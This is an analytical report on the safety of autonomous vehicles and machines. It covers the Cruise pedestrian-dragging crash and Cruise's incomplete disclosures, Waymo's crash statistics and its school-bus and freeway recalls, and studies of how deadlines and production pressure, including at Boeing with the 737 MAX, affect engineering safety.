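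Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse what its car had done, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told officials. Cruise filed the results with one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, who landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also found that a contributing factor was the software's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane.

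A person who had felt the impact would have stayed put and looked, but the software chose between two responses. It would make an emergency stop after a severe collision and pull over after a less serious one, so that the car did not block traffic. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. To choose between the responses, the software had to work out which part of the car had been hit.

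The Cruise taxi's software used its latest tracking data to locate the woman, but just before the impact the laser scanners that supplied this data could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on to find a place to stop.

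One of the Cruise taxi's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify them as part of a person or track them. The taxi stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block.

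Cruise's fallback manoeuvre depended on the same uncertain information as its main software. A safer rule would have been to stay still after any collision unless the software could establish that nobody was under or against the car. This would sometimes have left a taxi blocking a lane unnecessarily, but that is a much smaller harm than dragging someone.

### What Cruise did not tell its regulators

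Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It found that by 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer had posted in an internal channel that the taxi had probably moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including some senior leaders, knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that morning. Cruise also had a 45-second video of the dragging.

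Cruise's representatives did not bring up the dragging in any of the day's briefings:

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (federal) | The video kept freezing or going blank | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise probably tried to show the full video, but the DMV says it ended at the first stop | 13 October |
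| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | A Cruise employee telephoned, and the two sides disagree about whether he offered to show the video | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and officials asked why the car had moved | During the meeting |

Cruise planned to show NHTSA the video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Notes from the preparation for the meeting record a senior lawyer's view that the car's movement was the "Biggest issue candidly". The team had an answer ready about the movement, but when the connection failed and nobody asked, they did not mention it. A colleague wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the taxi moved again, so at least one person at Cruise knew by then that NHTSA had probably missed the most important part.

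Cruise did send NHTSA the complete video that afternoon, but the written report it filed about an hour later also left out the dragging. The form asked for details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report and asked three colleagues to approve it, including the lawyer who had considered the movement the biggest issue. The reviewers changed some wording, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. A second report a week later also omitted it. Cruise included it only in November, after GM intervened.

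Cruise was more misleading towards the press. Its leaders were determined to correct early news stories that had wrongly blamed the taxi for the whole accident, so they showed journalists a clip that ended when the taxi hit the woman. Staff also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so on the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior communications staff had learned this was false. The leaders had considered correcting the company's public statement, but decided that editing it would damage their credibility.

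### Did Cruise intend to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and shown it to three city departments. A company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would have been foolish to show it to other agencies that might tell the DMV, and the DMV did learn of it from another agency.

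The finding has limits because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Such relief does not prove that they had planned to hide the dragging, but employees who felt it probably understood what the DMV had missed and could have told the agency.

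In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The law firm may still have been right that nobody planned the silence in the meetings, but the admission makes it hard to attribute the written report to poor coordination alone.

### The cost to Cruise

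The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In January 2024 Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions. It also announced that nine people, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams, had left in December over its response to the crash. Vogt had also left, and the company had cut about a quarter of its workforce.

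Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle its case and eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. With the fine in November, the penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits and officials' trust damaged the company far more than the penalties did.

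GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the technical work into driver assistance for its own cars. It cited growing competition from other robotaxi companies and the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash was therefore not the only reason for the closure, though losing its driverless permits in its home state had left Cruise in a poor position to compete.

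### Where each company lost the principle

Both companies professed to put safety first, but they lost that principle at different stages:

| Stage | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | No goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and no hard braking just to soften a crash | Pull over after a less serious collision, without first ruling out a person under the car |
| Backups | Volvo's braking off, and one operator instead of two | A stop triggered by unusual wheel readings, after 20 feet |
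| Operation | A distracted operator and few checks | No comparable failure by staff |
| Correction | Testing stopped the next day, and Uber changed the design | Driverless service continued for three weeks, and Cruise omitted the dragging from its briefings |

Uber gave up most of its safety protection before the car was on the road. Its engineers chose the braking rules deliberately, and its managers chose to remove the second operator. There is no evidence that anyone expected these choices to kill a pedestrian, so Uber did not simply break a promise. But it also cannot claim to have made a serious effort, because it had nobody whose main job was to consider what would happen if the software and the operator failed at the same time.

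The behaviour of Cruise's car looks more like an honest failure. Its engineers had written a rule for what the car should do after a collision, but few people would have imagined a pedestrian being thrown from the next lane and ending up under the car. The company pointed out that this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles, although that record is weak evidence about such a rare situation.

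Cruise's response to the crash is harder to excuse. On 3 October its safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise later developed an update that would have kept the taxi still, but for the three weeks until the DMV suspended its permits, it continued to carry passengers in driverless cars that could have made the same mistake.

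## What has service on public roads revealed that testing did not?

Cruise had covered a little over five million miles when one of its taxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, but they also drove past school buses that had stopped for children and into freeway construction zones. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents that led to its recall, so those incidents would not have appeared in crash statistics.

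### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the five areas where it has driven most (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta):

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
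| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

These rates imply that Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include crashes that were other people's fault, and they count injuries to anyone involved, not just to Waymo's passengers. The advantage varies with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance |
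|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 88 | 169 |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement of these and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driverless car can do a lot to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but much less to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

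The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust the benchmark to give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. For the any-injury figure, they also allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human total would fall from about 1,020 injury crashes to about 700, but Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer.

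Waymo's 95% confidence intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The interval for the reduction in serious crashes, based on 3 crashes, is 85% to 99%. The interval for all injury crashes is narrower, at 79% to 85%, because there were more of them.

Peer-reviewed papers support the method. Scanlon and colleagues published the benchmarks in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues applied them to Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles in 2024 and to 56.7 million in 2025. Waymo says the 2025 paper found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at junctions. The results have hardly changed since, although the distance has grown almost fivefold. The research is largely Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations.

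Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The second comparison matters because a new car with good brakes and sensors should be safer than an old one, whoever is driving.

Critics have focused on gaps in the figures. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates also consider the data incomplete. Waymo itself acknowledges that its cities have little snow and that the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. The average human driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are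 drunk or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. These gaps might reduce Waymo's advantage, but they are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference in injury crashes with pedestrians.

### Deaths, and other companies' cars

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. With so few expected, a difference of one death would be mostly chance. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for Waymo's city streets.

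There is some indirect evidence from simulation that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurate the simulation is, and old crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make. For now, it is reasonable to expect that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, but the road data do not establish it.

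The figures also combine every version of the software since driverless service began. Waymo has a good reason to do this, since splitting the miles into small groups would make each result less certain. But a bad update could go unnoticed in the average for a long time, especially if it made the cars break a rule without crashing.

The record also covers only Waymo. Tesla and Zoox robotaxis use different sensors and software, so their passengers cannot assume the same level of safety. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 14 million miles on similar streets without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate was below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. It would also have to publish its mileage and crashes in enough detail for others to check.

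### Why the cars drove past school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign when it lets children on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Children may be about to cross in front of the bus, which hides them from other drivers until they step out.

Waymo's software also had a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which included both public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, this rule came to override the requirement to stay stopped after Waymo released software on 20 August 2025 with a different method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet was running it by mid-September. A car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, would now sometimes calculate that it was in the way of the bus or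 another priority vehicle and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The rule about priority vehicles was older than the update. The mistake was in the ranking of the two rules, and it had no visible effect until the new predictions brought them into conflict. This kind of fault is easy to miss in testing. Engineers might check the prediction software and find that it had improved. They might also test whether the car stops for a school bus and record a pass as soon as it does. To find the fault, they would have to keep the bus there with its lights flashing and see whether the car remained stopped.

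The first event that Waymo traced to the fault occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had gone back in. Nobody issued a ticket, but Waymo's monitoring detected the event. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that other such incidents had occurred, partly because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

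Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which the cars passed school buses. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular software release. The company installed an urgent fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. By then the police or school authorities had issued 12 citations that Waymo attributes to the fault, the last on 14 November.

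### Austin asks Waymo to stay away at school hours

The Austin Independent School District had counted more incidents than that, and on 20 November it sent Waymo a letter listing 19 since the start of the school year. In one, according to Michigan Public (2025), the car passed the bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* that five of the 19 cases came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates. Some cars did not receive the hotfix until 17 November, so these five cases do not prove that it failed. However, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three cases after 17 November.

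The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked the company whether it had done so or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district told Reuters that Waymo had refused, and that another of the company's cars had passed a bus on 1 December while children were boarding.

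Waymo's Safety Board considered the matter on 2 December, including data on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to conduct a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, as saying that Waymo was proud of having 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the hotfix, so the filing did not change how they drove, but it publicly committed Waymo to a description of the fault and a date by which the company had fixed it.

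### A wrong answer from Michigan

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

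While it waited, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

The hotfix had corrected the ranking of two rules in the software, but it could not prevent a human assistant from giving the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave it. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have been careless or working too fast.

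Whatever the reason, the design gave one mistaken answer too much influence. The assistant's wrong "No" sent an empty car past children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have made it wait a little longer. Because a wrong "No" is so much more dangerous, it makes sense to require more evidence for that answer. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm that a bus is inactive, or keep the car still while its own cameras detect flashing red lights. Either measure would sometimes leave a car waiting unnecessarily behind a parked bus, which seems acceptable.

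### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the hotfix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Public schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations, in addition to the 19 in Austin.

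Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and stresses that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the hotfix proves that the violations continued, but the hotfix may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the hotfix, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before and 15 in the ten months after, for example, most would have come after the hotfix even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. The rate per mile would have fallen by even more if the fleet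 had grown. The incidents may also have different causes, as the one on 12 January shows.

Waymo's answer has a similar weakness. A car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a ticket, as happened in the first known case, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

A much better measure would be how many times Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus per 1,000 they met, before and after the fix. Waymo should be able to calculate something close to this, since its engineers found the fault by studying a rise in the rate of such events. If the fix worked, the company has good reason to publish the figure, which would let parents in Austin judge the fix for themselves.

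### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's cars also had trouble with freeway construction zones, a weakness the crash comparison could not show because it excludes freeways. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a couple's account of a taxi speeding through one such zone with police following it.

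NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the Bay Area incidents: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. As with the school buses, the software may have put a sensible rule ahead of a more important one. Waymo began installing a remedy on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The recall, filed in July, covered 3,871 vehicles.

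Waymo's cars had more incidents in closed lanes in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the California DMV said that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it throughout the state.

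Waymo then suspended freeway service nationwide, on 18 November according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. Two days later it announced two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns junctions where someone directs traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. It had already updated the software for hand signals.

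In the hand-signal cases, the cars failed to stay stopped when police officers directed them to. In the school-bus cases, too, the cars often stopped but moved off too soon, and the Cruise taxi had also stopped before it dragged the woman. These cases suggest that engineers should test a car's decision to move off again as thoroughly as its ability to stop in time, with scenes that last until the bus has left or the officer has waved the car through.

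Not every recall fits this pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, concerns cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them will have more recalls than one that doesn't. A fault that returns after its remedy is more worrying. Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes again about three months after they returned to freeways, so either the June remedy was incomplete or the new incidents had a cause that its tests did not cover.

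### Two open cases near schools

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car was cautious enough, given that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Investigators will also examine the car's speed and what it did after the impact. NHTSA has not found a defect.

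The question about caution matters because fast reactions may not be enough. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph, but only 6.6 metres from 15 mph. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead, the car stops in time at 15 mph but not at 25 mph. A careful driver who sees a crossing guard and double-parked cars slows down before any child appears. The investigation will have to establish whether the Waymo car should have been going more slowly.

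NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, opened on 9 October, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones while children are arriving or leaving. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, which could show that speeding happened but not how often. NHTSA estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

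### Do fewer crashes excuse the violations?

The case for being lenient with Waymo starts from public health. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed the company's data on almost 100 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) presents the result as compelling evidence that driverless cars are a public health breakthrough. Waymo also cites modelling by RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If that is right, overreacting to the school-bus incidents could lead to more deaths. People who give up robotaxis because of the incidents will probably travel with human drivers instead, and are then more likely to be in a serious crash.

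Waymo's crash record is a strong argument against taking all its cars off the road. It would excuse the school bus violations only if obeying the rule made the cars crash more. But the cars avoid crashes by detecting hazards well, braking early and removing the risk of a drunk driver, and they could do all of this and still wait for school buses.

Human drivers also break the rule. Five passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting. If human drivers pass stopped school buses more often than Waymo's cars do, replacing them with robotaxis may make children safer even with the fault. That would not excuse Waymo's cars, because the law forbids passing a stopped school bus however often others do it. A software fault can also do more harm than one driver's bad decision, because it can repeat that decision in thousands of cars. The company can correct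 them all in a few days, which is an advantage of software, but this also makes a slow or incomplete correction harder to excuse.

Waymo argued in its recall report that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This ability probably reduced the danger. But the rule exists because the bus can hide a child, and a roof sensor cannot see through a bus any better than a driver can. Children also learn that traffic stops for the school bus, so they may step out less carefully. The absence of collisions is reassuring, but a few dozen known incidents are too few to estimate the risk well. By the 3/n rule, even 30 passes without a collision would only rule out a risk above about one in ten per pass.

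The hardest question is what Waymo should have done in November 2025, when Austin's schools asked it to stay off the roads at certain hours. Here there was a real trade-off. Suppose the company drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during those hours (an invented figure), and that human drivers replaced all of them. At the injury rates Waymo publishes for Austin, 3.25 crashes per million miles for people and 0.52 for its own cars, this would add

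0.05 × (3.25 − 0.52) ≈ 0.14

injury crashes a week, or about one every seven weeks. Most would be minor. At Austin's rates for serious injuries, a halt would have to last more than two years to cause one additional serious crash.

A halt of a few weeks, until Waymo could show that its cars stayed stopped, would therefore have had a small but real downside. Continuing service carried an unknown chance of hitting a child because of a fault that the company had already admitted and could not yet prove it had fixed. Reasonable people could weigh these differently, but the district's request looks modest. It covered a few hours a day in one city, and it came from the people responsible for the children. Waymo accepted a much broader restriction the following spring, when it limited its freeway service after cars entered construction zones, and it could also have restricted service during the school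 run.

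## Do deadlines and competition weaken safety?

Commercial pressure is an obvious possible cause of failures like Uber's. The explanation is that managers who fear a rival will launch first set an early date, staff then test less or keep their doubts to themselves, and the machine goes into service with a fault that more time would have revealed. Each step is a separate causal claim. Companies also neglect safety because they lack expertise or because nobody foresaw the danger, which can happen without a deadline. To show that pressure is to blame, researchers would have to compare similar people or companies under more and less pressure. Few studies do this, and most of them concern software or other industries rather than robots.

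### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

A professional code might offer some protection against pressure if it made developers more careful. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Half of them read the code before saying what they would do in 11 short scenarios, and the other half were told only that ethics was important. The researchers' university quotes Murphy-Hill as saying that there was "no significant difference in the results" (NC State, 2018).

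This is fairly good evidence that reading a code once does little. It doesn't show that codes are useless. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, and with about 84 people per group, the experiment could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points on a single yes-or-no scenario. Participants also faced no deadline, boss or rival, so the experiment can't show how pressure affects ethical decisions.

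The researchers found one hint that news stories might influence people more than guidelines do. According to the research-summary site It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. But the sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may have cared more about ethics to begin with. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies that support the main result, suggesting that guidelines alone do not change what professionals decide.

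### What happens when people are in a hurry

A famous psychology experiment did vary the pressure. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 theology students one at a time to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The researchers had told some students that they had time to spare and others that they were already late:

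| Hurry | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Medium | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Half the students were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger. This made no significant difference to whether they helped, although the groups were too small to rule out an effect. The result may not apply to engineers with a code of ethics, because hurrying across a campus for a few minutes is very different from working towards a launch date for a year.

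Experiments with software developers have found less harm from time pressure. In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) had 54 people review requirements and write test cases, with and without time pressure. Participants worked more efficiently under pressure, and the researchers found no significant loss of effectiveness. In an experiment by Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019), 42 graduate students mostly wrote tests that confirmed the software did what it should, and few that tried to make it fail, but time pressure did not make this bias significantly worse.

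The wider literature is more negative. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020), in *Time pressure in software engineering*, selected 102 papers from more than 5,000 and concluded that most of the high-quality studies found higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure. Suppose a tester finds 20 faults in four hours, or 14 in two. The tester finds 40% more faults per hour in the shorter session, so a manager who tracks only productivity will conclude that the deadline worked, but six more faults remain in the product.

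The closest thing to evidence on release decisions comes from medicine. Since 1992 the US drug regulator has worked to fixed deadlines for reviewing new drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. Regulators disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so bunch up before the deadline, which would produce some of the same pattern without haste. Even so, the result is a reason to closely examine any machine approved just before its announced launch.

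### "Just a prototype"

Start-ups have little money and few staff, and may close if they launch late. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) studied three artificial intelligence projects in start-up-like settings. Developers accepted that ethics mattered in general but saw it as a concern for later because the product was unfinished, an excuse that gave the paper its title, *"This is Just a Prototype"*. The study covered only three projects and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common this attitude is or whether established companies do better.

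The excuse that a system is just a prototype is reasonable only while it stays in the laboratory. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a public road was a prototype. Habits formed while building a prototype can also carry over into later development. If nobody records hazards in the first year, someone has to reconstruct them later from a design that is already expensive to change.

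*Analysis of Software Engineering Practices in General Software and Machine Learning Startups* (2023) reviews earlier research and reports that quality assurance is largely absent in most software start-ups. In one study it covers, teams did not test their first version. In another, start-ups regarded standard development practices as a waste of time. Skipping these practices may be reasonable for a photo-sharing app, where users can report faults and nobody gets hurt, but the same habit is dangerous at a company that makes 60-kilogram robots.

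### Staff who raise concerns

Engineers often notice problems. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often lacked the power to resolve them, partly because they feared losing their jobs or visas and partly because their employers rewarded other things.

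In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) used about 25 interviews to study people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. They describe three obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, they rewarded measurable goals although ethics was hard to measure, and they reorganised teams so often that staff lost the contacts they relied on. Staff who raised an ethical issue close to a launch therefore took a considerable personal risk. One consultant also blamed venture capital, saying it lets companies release harmful products "without necessarily having a real market need".

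A newer survey suggests that the problem persists. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in a range of roles and countries and found that they often lacked the support they needed to deal with ethical problems. Women, disabled people and members of ethnic minorities reported concerns more often. This is a weakness for a company that relies on people speaking up about safety, if those who see the most problems also risk the most by raising them.

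Many concerns never reach a manager because staff consider them outside their remit. In *Power and Play* (2024), three corporate teams and one activist team played a game meant to start a broad discussion of AI ethics. Power relations within a team and ideas about what was "in scope" affected whether people were willing to criticise. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that some decisions do belong elsewhere, such as whether a company should build a product at all. For example, an engineer who doubts that a robot should be in a home with toddlers can improve its padding but probably cannot cancel the home version.

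All these studies rely on what people say about their own workplaces, and people with a grievance may be more likely to volunteer. The studies show that some staff feel unable to act, but not how often that leads to an unsafe product or how many of the concerns were justified. The participants were also mostly software workers, and robot makers might listen more carefully to concerns because a robot can break someone's arm. The lawsuits against Figure AI and Tesla suggest that robot makers don't always listen, if the allegations are true.

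### Production pressure at Boeing

The best-documented case of commercial pressure on an automatic control function is the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

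A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), puts production pressure first among five themes. Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival aircraft, the Airbus A320neo, and airlines wanted a new 737 that their existing pilots could fly with little extra training. The committee obtained internal records that show how this affected the handling of MCAS:

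- Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to need simulator training.
- Minutes from 2013 record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. Staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.
- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.
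- In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. It planned to fix this in 2020 and kept delivering them.

The first two items are unusually good evidence because they connect a commercial goal (avoiding simulator training) to a specific decision (playing down MCAS). Most pilots did not know MCAS existed until after the first crash. It is less clear that pressure explains the decision to let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. Boeing knew how to use two sensors, because its earlier version for a military tanker did so, but engineers may have thought one was enough because they had underestimated the danger.

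Factory workers were also under pressure. Ed Pierson, a senior manager on the 737 production line, warned in June 2018 that exhausted workers were making mistakes and recommended stopping the line, but Boeing kept it running. In 2016, Boeing had surveyed its employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% said they saw potential for undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

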